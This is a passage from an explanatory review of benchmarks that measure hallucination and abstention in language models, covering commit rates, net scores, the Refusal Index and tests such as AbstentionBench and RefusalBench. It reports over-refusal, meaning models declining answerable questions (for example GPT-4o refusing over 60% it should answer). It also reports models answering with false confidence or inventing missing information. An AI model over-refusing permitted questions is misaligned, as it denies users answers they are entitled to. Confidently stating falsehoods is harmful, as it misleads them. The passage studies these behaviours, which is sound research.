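| GPT-5 | 1 | −10 | 39% | 49% | 88% | 44% | 51% |

The commit rates are lower bounds because they count only right and wrong answers and leave out partial answers, which are also attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its right and wrong answers add up to 91.0%, so the other 2.4% must be partial answers. Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%, compared with 85% in the table, so it gave partial answers to about 3% of the questions. If Fable 5.2 gives partial answers about as often, its true commit rate is 93% or 94%.

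GPT-6 Astra's row shows how little a net score reveals by itself. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra on one of the last version 1 leaderboards. A model could get that score with 44% right and none wrong, or with 72% right and 28% wrong. Fable 5.1, which had almost the same score, is close to the second case. Judging by its score alone, GPT-6 Astra could be close to the first.

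Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is between 45% and about 65%. The lower limit comes from a short news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, in which Voss (2026) describes Carbon's hallucination rate as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The upper limit comes from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon gave so few wrong answers that it would have beaten 64, and so placed in the top three, if it had got more than about 65% right. The lower limit has the weaker source, but even without it, a 4.2% hallucination rate means that Carbon answered at most 4.2% of all questions wrongly.

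Fable 5.2 answers nearly everything and gets about one answer in eight wrong, while Carbon leaves at least a third of the questions without a definite right or wrong answer and gets at most about one in twenty of its answers wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If Carbon gets 65% right, it is better once a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it gets only 45% right, the threshold is about 3.5 times. The net score treats the harm and the good as equal, so Fable 5.2 scores higher wherever Carbon falls in that range.

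The Fable rows describe a product that can use more than one model, because Anthropic's system passes questions flagged by a safety filter to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the first Claude Fable 5 in June and found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks across its overall index, mostly on scientific questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience. Without a fallback, some of those questions would presumably have ended in policy refusals, lowering the commit rate on AA-Omniscience for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

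Small differences between the highest effort settings also mean little. Fable 5.2's accuracy is 79%, 78% and 77% at its three highest settings, and its share of wrong answers is 12% or 13% at each. With 3,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, because the questions are a sample. (The margin for a comparison between settings is smaller, since all of them were tested on the same questions.) More effort may raise accuracy slightly in this range, and there is no sign that it adds errors.

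### High and low commit rates, high and low safety

Drawing a line at 75% on both the commit rate and the safe-answer rate gives four combinations, and at least one model fits each.

| | Safe-answer rate above 75% | Safe-answer rate below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit rate above 75% | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Commit rate below 75% | Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.1 Opus |

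The first box is the hardest to reach because it requires high accuracy. A model that answers 91% of the questions can keep its safe-answer rate at 88% only if most of its answers are right. In November 2025, no model could have been in this box unless a great many of its answers were partial, because the highest accuracy was 39%. A model that answers more than 75% of the questions with at most 39% right must get more than 36% wrong or partially right.

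GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had high commit rates, but many of their answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 96% of the questions and got 40% wrong.

Models with low commit rates and high safe-answer rates can differ widely in accuracy. Carbon gets at least close to half the questions right, while Haiku got 16%. LFM3-1.7B is probably even less accurate. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size, so it is unlikely to know many expert-level facts. If it got 5% of the questions right, its 8% hallucination rate would mean that it got nearly 8% wrong. More than half of its definite answers would then be false, but its safe-answer rate would still be 92%. On one of the last version 1 leaderboards, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

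Whether any model can fall in the last box depends on where the lines are. With both lines at 50%, the box would always be empty, because a model that answers fewer than half of the questions can't get more than half of them wrong. With both at 75%, a model falls in the box if it answers fewer than 75% of the questions and gets more than 25% of all questions wrong. More than a third of its answers are then wrong, even though it declines more than a quarter of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was in this box, with 36% right and 31% wrong, and still had the best net score at the time. None of the 2026 models with complete enough figures to place are in it. Models have learned more since then, so one that declines a quarter of the questions now tends to be right on most of the rest.

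### Newer models with more right answers and more wrong ones

A new model often answers more questions than the one it replaces, and some of the extra answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the version 1 questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, the same 1.8-point increase as right answers, so the net score stayed level. Accuracy on answered questions fell from about 75% to 74%.

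The newer model is slightly more accurate than the older one, but its hallucination rate is clearly worse, so either figure alone is misleading. The two models have the same net score, but if an error does more harm than a right answer does good, the older model was slightly better on this test.

Claude Opus 5 followed the same pattern. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. With these figures, Opus 5 must also have given more wrong answers, unless Opus 4.8 was already getting at least 75% of questions right, and no model was close to that in July. If Opus 4.8 had got 50% right, for example, wrong answers would have risen from 18% of all questions to 21.5%.

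The 50% in that article doesn't match the table above, which is based on the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis showed later in the summer. In the table, Opus 5 didn't get 39% of all questions right and gave wrong answers to 24%, so about 62% of its misses were wrong answers. Rounding can't explain a gap that large. A different effort setting or a different grader might, since the grader has changed from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna since the benchmark began. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable than either figure alone because both figures come from the same article.

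Google's models moved the other way. On the version 1 leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintained in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro has an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. Wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%, and the commit rate fell from 96% to 77%. If the newer model had declined the additional questions at random, accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points instead of one. Either it was much better at declining questions it would have gotten wrong, or it could answer enough new questions correctly to make up for the right answers it no longer gave.

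Fable 5 then took the lead in June without any such change in caution. In the later figures, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 22% of the questions wrong, but Fable 5 got 65% right, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis also attributed the lead mainly to higher accuracy.

Over the life of version 1, most of the progress came from gains in knowledge. In November 2025, Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and 39% incorrectly, and declined or only partially answered the other 22%. Ten months later, the figures for Fable 5.1 were 67%, 24% and 9%. The share of wrong answers was 15 points lower, even though Fable 5.1 declined less often. But its hallucination rate was higher than Grok 4's (73% against 64%), because it answered a larger share of the questions it couldn't get right.

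The most accurate model has usually not been the one with the lowest hallucination rate. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. As of December, Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

### What the test conditions do to the figures

AA-Omniscience instructs models that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong, which should lower their commit rates. Most chatbot users give no such instruction, so a model may answer more freely in everyday use. Consistent with this, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of SimpleQA Verified questions when Epoch AI prompted it with the question alone, but it declined or only partly answered 23% of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

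Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, because it declined less often on the test where it was told that declining was acceptable. It declined 82% of the questions in Epoch AI's test, which didn't encourage declining, and probably about 58% on AA-Omniscience, which did. The second figure is inferred from the attempt rates on AA-Omniscience at launch, the lowest of which were 42% and 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38%, so the 42% is almost certainly its attempt rate. The difference between the tests' questions must have had a large effect, and perhaps the model's settings did too. Haiku declined far more often than Gemini on both tests, so the order of the two models is the same, but their commit rates differ from one test to the other.

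Harder questions lower most of these figures even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15. Its commit rate is 85%, its accuracy on answered questions is 71%, its safe-answer rate is 75% and its net score is 35. A revision that drops saturated questions might remove 30 of the ones the model got right, leaving 30 right, 25 wrong and 15 declined out of 70. Its commit rate then falls to 79%, its accuracy on answered questions to 55%, its safe-answer rate to 64% and its net score to 7.

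The hallucination rate stays at 25 out of 40 in this example because it excludes questions that the model gets right. Despite its faults, it is the only measure that doesn't change when easy questions are removed. (Version 1.1 also added questions, so even this rate isn't strictly comparable between versions.) The example also suggests that the table understates the progress from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, because the newer model's accuracy is 12 points higher on a set of questions that most models find harder.

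The questions were chosen to be difficult, so none of these numbers estimates how often a model is wrong in ordinary conversation. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that their reliability classes are relative to the other models in the test and may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the original set, which could favour models from the same family if its phrasing is easier for them, though GPT-5's own net score of −10 suggests that any such help was limited.

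Leaked questions seem to be a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis publishes part of the version 1.1 set and keeps the rest private. A model trained on the public questions would do better on those than on the private ones. When that version launched, the net scores of 86 models on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public questions were new at launch, so the comparison will become more informative as developers release models trained after October 2026.

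The ban on tools probably creates the largest difference from everyday use, where many chatbots can search the web for facts they lack. Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters when a model can search, because it has to know what to search for. In their example, a model asked about "MCP" should search for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but a less knowledgeable model might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

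A low commit rate also matters less when search is available. If a model recognises that it doesn't know something, the system can run a search instead of returning "I don't know", whereas a confident wrong answer gives it no reason to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but decline readily, may suit such systems. AA-Omniscience can't confirm this because it tests models without search, and a model that declines in a closed test may not use a search engine well.

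## How can one tell whether a model declines the right questions?

Models decline different questions, so their accuracy on answered questions is measured on different sets. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on short questions about Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the questions and answered 73% of the rest correctly, while GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 55% of the rest correctly. Llama had the highest accuracy on answered questions of the 13 models, but GPT-4o might have matched it if it had also declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

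The figures also don't show which model knows more. Llama answered 32% of all the questions correctly. If it had also answered the questions it declined, its total would have been between 32% and 88%, depending on how many of the extra answers were right. For GPT-4o, the range is 53% to 57%.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat declined questions as missing data. They imagine a customer choosing between two image-recognition services, each with a free version that sometimes declines and a paid version that always answers. The customer wants to know which paid version is better but can try only the free ones. Accuracy on the answers a free version gives is a poor guide, because a service that declines the images it handles badly looks better than it is. The customer needs the average score each service would get if it couldn't decline,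 which Choe and colleagues call the counterfactual score.

The customer can estimate that score if the service declines partly at random. If it answers a random half of the blurry photographs, the customer can use its results on those to estimate how it would do on the rest. But if it declines every blurry photograph, the customer can't tell from its other answers how it would do on them. A language model that declined every question about minor footballers would pose the same problem, and an evaluator would have to get the missing answers another way.

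### Making the comparison fair

The simplest fix is to compare models at the same commit rate. In Bang and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B both declined 57% of the questions, but only 44% of Claude's answers were right. Llama did clearly better, with more right answers and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Commit rates rarely match this closely by chance, so an evaluator usually has to adjust the prompts, or rank each model's answers by a confidence score and keep the same number of top answers from each. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether the better model knows more or is better at choosing what to answer.

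An evaluator can also compare two models only on the questions that both answered. Suppose a cautious model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, for an A of 90%, while a bolder model answers all 100 and gets 70 right, for an A of 70%. If the bolder model got 37 of the same 40 questions right, its lower A comes entirely from the 60 questions that the cautious model skipped, of which it got 33 right.

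This comparison favours the cautious model, because the 40 questions are the ones it was confident enough to answer. A loss is therefore strong evidence against it, while a narrow win means little. The shared questions also tend to be easy, and comparing answers to them can't show whether the cautious model was right to skip the rest.

To find out, the evaluator has to make the model answer the questions it declined, as the instruction to guess did for GPT-5-mini. If the model declined the right questions, it should do much worse on them than on the ones it chose to answer. This assumes that a forced answer is as good as the one the model would have given freely, which may not be true if the model puts less work into a guess.

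### How many answers are behind the percentage?

A cautious model also gives the evaluator fewer answers, which makes the estimate of A less precise. The 95% interval for A is about ±1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of answers, not the number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a commit rate of 90% and an A of 90% gives 900 answers, and the interval is about ±2 points. A model with a commit rate of 10% and the same A gives 100 answers, and the interval is about ±6 points.

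Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, report a real case on SimpleQA in which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same A, at 36% and 37%. GPT-4.1 declined 6% of the questions, and the interval for its A runs from 34% to 39%. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93%, and its interval runs from 29% to 45%. Despite the similar values of A, GPT-4.1 got 34% of all the questions right and Haiku got 2%.

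### One number for the whole curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes a model's performance across all commit rates instead of at just one. It averages the error rate among the model's answers over every possible commit rate, from giving only its most confident answer to answering the full test, so a lower area is better.

The first model in the earlier worked example gets 57 of 100 questions right when it answers everything. If its confidence were useless, its error rate would be 43% at every commit rate, so the area would be 43%. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the area would be 11%. With the confidence levels in the example, the area is 16.5%, which is 83% of the way from useless to perfect.

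The raw area reflects both knowledge and discrimination. The second model in that example gets 88 questions right when it answers everything. Even if its confidence were useless, its area would be 12%, still better than the first model's 16.5%. To measure discrimination alone, an evaluator should therefore report where a model's area falls between the areas that useless and perfect confidence would give it.

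Both versions require an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the model would decline, but a chatbot that replies "I don't know" gives neither.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues propose the Refusal Index, a measure that uses a model's ordinary replies. It is the rank correlation between the chance that the model declines a question and the chance that its answer would be wrong. The index is 1 if both chances rank the questions in the same order, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to decline questions it would answer correctly.

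The evaluator runs the test in two passes. In the first, the model may decline questions. In the second, the evaluator repeats only the declined questions, tells the model to always answer, and marks any remaining refusal as wrong. Each question then falls into one of four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, declined but right when forced, or declined and wrong when forced.

These counts record one reply per question, so they don't directly measure how likely the model was to decline or to be wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, the model's tendency to decline it and its difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the refusal score passes one cut-off and errs when the difficulty score passes another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the two cut-offs, so only ρ remains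 to be estimated. Pan and colleagues choose the value of ρ that makes the four counts most likely and calculate the index as (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. Declining at random would avoid about 25 of those errors, which gives an index of 0. Avoiding 34 gives an index of 0.52, avoiding 40 gives 0.80, and avoiding all 50 gives 1.

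Pan and colleagues tested 16 models. The table shows seven of them on SimpleQA.

| Model | Declined | Right, of all questions | A | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 5% | 20% | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
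| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 38% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

In the example with 50 errors, a model with the Claude models' index would avoid 34 of them, and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's would avoid 27, only two more than by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same A. Claude's refusals match its errors much better, but Qwen gave about four times as many right answers. A high index doesn't mean that a model knows much or that its threshold is sensible, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's 2% shows.

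The same calculation on GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results, with and without the instruction to guess, gives an index of about 0.6. This is higher than the index for any of the 16 models, although the prompts were different and the second run repeated every question instead of only the declined ones.

The index seems to capture something that stays stable when the threshold changes. Pan and colleagues used four prompts to vary how often the models declined. Averaged over models, the standard deviation across prompts was 19% of the mean for A and 8% for the index. They also asked each question 100 times and measured whether the model declined more often when it was likely to be wrong. This measure takes much more computation than the index, and the two had a correlation of 0.85.

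Differences in accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. A model's developer predicted its index better than its accuracy did. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models had a higher index than expected from their accuracy, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models had a lower one.

Supplying documents could make models worse at choosing which questions to decline. Five open models had an average index of 0.48 on Wikipedia questions without documents. The average was 0.24 when Pan and colleagues mixed in an equal number of questions whose documents contradicted each other, and 0.32 with documents that lacked the answer.

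The index has several limits. It needs about 25% more questions than A for similar stability. It is not very informative about a model that almost never declines, and Pan and colleagues' code gives a model that never declines an index of 0, the same as one that declines at random. It isn't meant for policy refusals, which would look like poor judgment about what the model knows. Its ranking of models also varied a fair amount between datasets and prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the index scored 0.47 and the F-score 0.90, though much of the F-score's consistency came from stable differences in accuracy and refusal rates. The published results appear to contain at least one mistake, because Gemma-3-12B's index of 0.25 lies outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

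The assumption of a normal distribution is hard to check. Pan and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, and it fitted best on average. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the four boxes contain only one free number. A formula with one adjustable parameter can usually match that number, whatever the true distribution is. The index's stability across prompts is better evidence for the assumption than the comparison of fits.

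### When is a refusal false?

A false refusal is a refusal to answer a question that the model could have answered correctly. Forcing the model to answer the questions it refused gives a direct estimate of how many refusals were false. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, about 9% of refusals were false by this standard.

Bang and colleagues use a looser standard. For each evaluation, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia articles, spread evenly over ten levels of prominence, so that developers cannot train on the test. Bang and colleagues assume that every model they test has seen Wikipedia in training, so they count every refusal as false. By this standard, Llama-3.1-405B has a false refusal rate of 57%.

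The true rate of false refusals is 57% only if Llama would have answered every declined question correctly, which is very unlikely because a model can't recall everything it has seen. Comparing two versions of a smaller Llama model gives a rough idea of how much lower the true rate is. Llama-3.1-70B declined 52% of the questions, and Llama-3.3-70B declined 20%. The newer version's share of right answers was 10 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 22 points higher. If the two versions know the same facts, only about 30% of the older version's extra refusals were false.

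Llama-3.1-405B looks better when results are broken down by difficulty. It declined more often on obscure topics, and the share of its answers that were wrong stayed fairly steady across topics from the most obscure to the most prominent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors when the topic was obscure. We would expect a steady error rate from a model that declines more as the questions get harder.

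### Questions with no valid answer

Some questions cannot be answered correctly because they rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or concern something nobody knows.

On a test made up only of questions that a model should decline, every definite answer is an error, so the error rate equals the commit rate, C, and the safe-answer rate equals 1 − C. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted only abstentions as correct. When told to abstain if evidence was lacking, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions and GPT-4o on all 100, so they scored 62% and 100%. In a separate test, the same instruction made GPT-4o decline one of ten questions that it could have answered from the text provided.

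Tests of logical consistency can also reward a model for not answering. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan found that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, almost never contradicted itself when asked about a statement and its negation, but it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the examples.

Bang and colleagues asked models about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Llama-3.1-405B treated 7% of them as real, GPT-4o 42% and Mistral-7B 86%. Llama's result is less impressive because it also declined many questions about real things. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals don't show that they recognised the invented medicines as invented.

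When a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, C and the safe-answer rate can change separately. Suppose 30% of the questions are unanswerable, and a model is right on 90% of the answerable questions it attempts, whichever ones it attempts.

| Policy | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | C | Right | Wrong | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 37% | 63% |
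| Declines mostly unanswerable questions | 97% | 10% | 71% | 61% | 10% | 90% |
| Declines at random | 71% | 71% | 71% | 45% | 26% | 74% |

The selective policy raises the safe-answer rate by 27 points and reduces right answers by only 2 points, while declining the same number of questions at random raises the safe-answer rate by 11 points and lowers right answers by 18. The evaluator can see this difference only by reporting refusals separately for the two kinds of question.

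### What mixed tests have found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and many answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern facts that changed after the models' training. Others don't make clear what the user wants or leave out part of the context. For example, nobody can say how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

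The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and mainly reported how often each model abstained when it should have. The rate ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that lacked the patient's details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The models seldom abstained when they shouldn't have, so their main fault was answering questions they should have declined.

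Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average, and it also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. The s1.1 model became more accurate on answerable problems but often invented the missing information in unanswerable ones. Letting it reason for longer further improved its accuracy but did not increase its abstention, and sometimes reduced it.

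In *AbstentionBench*, a language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real. The benchmark also sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that this omits questions that have an answer the model can't find, such as very hard mathematics problems. Declining such a problem is sensible, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Requiring the model to answer the questions it declined would separate these refusals from refusals of questions it could have answered correctly.

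*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested over 30 models on questions with accompanying documents. The researchers started with questions that leading models could answer and introduced flaws in 176 ways. In one example, the question is when "the company" took control of India, and the altered passage mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Companies. A model should still answer if the flaw is slight, and refuse for the right reason if it is serious.

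Claude 4 Sonnet was best on questions with a single document, refusing for the right reason on 73.0% of the seriously flawed ones. With several documents, its rate was only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Across models, the rates of false and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78. We would expect this if the models differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they spot flaws.

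Muhamed and colleagues planted a slight flaw in even the answerable questions, so GPT-4o's 60% doesn't measure how it handles ordinary ones. The prompt may also have contributed to that figure. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that, in its own test, the *RefusalBench* prompt, which limits models to the documents provided, made models decline many answerable questions.

That test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft, the same 30% share as in the example above. Thakur and colleagues gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asked some questions about features that the wiki documented only later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the wiki, made up a number. Qwen3 32B replied that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would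 provide no armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer.

Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's sources didn't mention the item, but Qwen had no evidence that it didn't exist. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date had a significant association with correct abstention. Supplying five passages from the old wiki raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting the model request up to two more searches then lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

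Thakur and colleagues also tested 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, which avoids comparing differently trained models. Without the wiki, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. The models mostly switched from admitting ignorance to denying that the item existed. This finding changes if such denials count as abstentions. With the wiki, the effect varied between models. In *RefusalBench*, giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason changed its refusal accuracy by less than a point. Reasoning therefore seems to cause more unwarranted answers only in some settings.

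### Late-2026 models with the right answer removed

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* reports results for some of the newest models. Its benchmark has 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each in two versions that both include an option to abstain. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another false option. Eight models answered each version three times.

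When the right answer was available, the models abstained in anywhere from 0% of replies (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra). The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time and the Claude models 36% to 49%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

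Astra abstained on 74% of the questions without a right answer, and Terra on less than 11%. Most of that gap was already present when the questions included the right answer, so an evaluator who used only the questions without one could overestimate how much better Astra was at noticing that the answer was missing. Astra also had the highest combined accuracy, which counts right answers when one was available and abstentions when none was. It scored 54%, while a model that always abstained would have scored 50%.

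The benchmark counts every abstention as false when the right answer was among the options, although Astra might have got many of those questions wrong. The published scores imply that Astra was right about nine times out of ten when it did answer those questions. After the right answer was removed, Astra still chose an option in 26% of its replies, compared with 37% before. One explanation is that Astra often chose the most plausible option without having learned the finding itself, so when the right option was removed, it chose the next most plausible one.

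## Can instructions or training change when a model answers without changing what it knows?

Developers can make a model decline more often by putting an instruction in the prompt, building a check around the model, or training it further. Any of these can reduce errors just by reducing the number of answers, so a useful evaluation compares accuracy before and after the change at the same commit rate and counts the right answers the model now withholds.

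### Two answers and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on SimpleQA in which a model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered accuracy as well as errors, but in all four models it removed far fewer right answers than withholding the same number of answers at random would have. For every 100 questions, it removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones, whereas random withholding would have removed about 20 right ones. Disagreement between two answers is therefore a useful warning that the model may be wrong, although the experiment doesn't compare the check with other ways of declining the same number of questions.

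Kalai and colleagues then added a note with the scoring rule to each question. For a threshold of 75%, for example, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and explained that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error. The table shows accuracy when the note contained an instruction to guess, and net scores with and without the note at a penalty of 1 (a threshold of 50%).

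| Model | Accuracy when told to guess, without and with the check | Net score, rule unstated, no check | Net score, rule stated, no check | Net score, rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 73% | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50%, 51% | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 51% | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46%, 47% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Declining earns nothing at a penalty of 0, so the researchers, not the models, changed the check there to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in accuracy at that penalty come from choosing better answers.

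Stating the rule helped even without the check. Grok 4's net score rose by 20 points, about as much as it had risen with the check when the rule was unstated. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% with the note to guess, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly. Without the note, it had declined about a third of the questions. If it answered nearly all of these with the note, roughly 27% of those extra answers were right, compared with 55% of the answers it gave without the note.

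In all but one of the cases tested, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have done better. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro fell short of 75% even though about 72% of its answers had been right with no rule stated, so it needed to be only slightly more selective.

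Kalai and colleagues interpret these scores as overconfidence. A model that assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right will answer at a 75% threshold, even if it follows the rule perfectly. But a model whose answers don't depend on the threshold could get the same score.

### Does a model that declines more obey the threshold?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study from November 2026, tries to separate these explanations in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. It tests each model at three stages of its later training, for a total of 12 versions. The questions come from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works.

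The study used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, with and without an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 questions that the 12 versions declined.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

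The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. But when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and also fell slightly without it. An evaluator who compared only the 20% and 91% figures might wrongly conclude that the line had taught the models to follow the rule.

Some individual decisions also conflicted with the rule. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold, it shouldn't answer the same question at 90%, unless the wording of the rule has changed its belief about the answer. Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%.

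With the extra line, reversals were rare. A model could decline nearly everything at every threshold because it estimated that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. To rule out mistaken estimates, the study gave the models the probability. Each prompt showed a question, the model's own answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and then the scoring rule. The model only had to choose whether to give the answer. At 70%, it should answer if the threshold is 50% and decline if it is 90%.

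The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They did somewhat better (0.182) when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one. Some of the models' decisions depended on their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the ability to apply a threshold. Larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B had to decide about its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

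The study also applied the threshold outside the model. It told each model to answer every question, asked in a separate conversation whether the answer was true, and converted the response into a calibrated probability. The system released the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At 75%, it answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 90%, it answered 4% and got 89% right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold.

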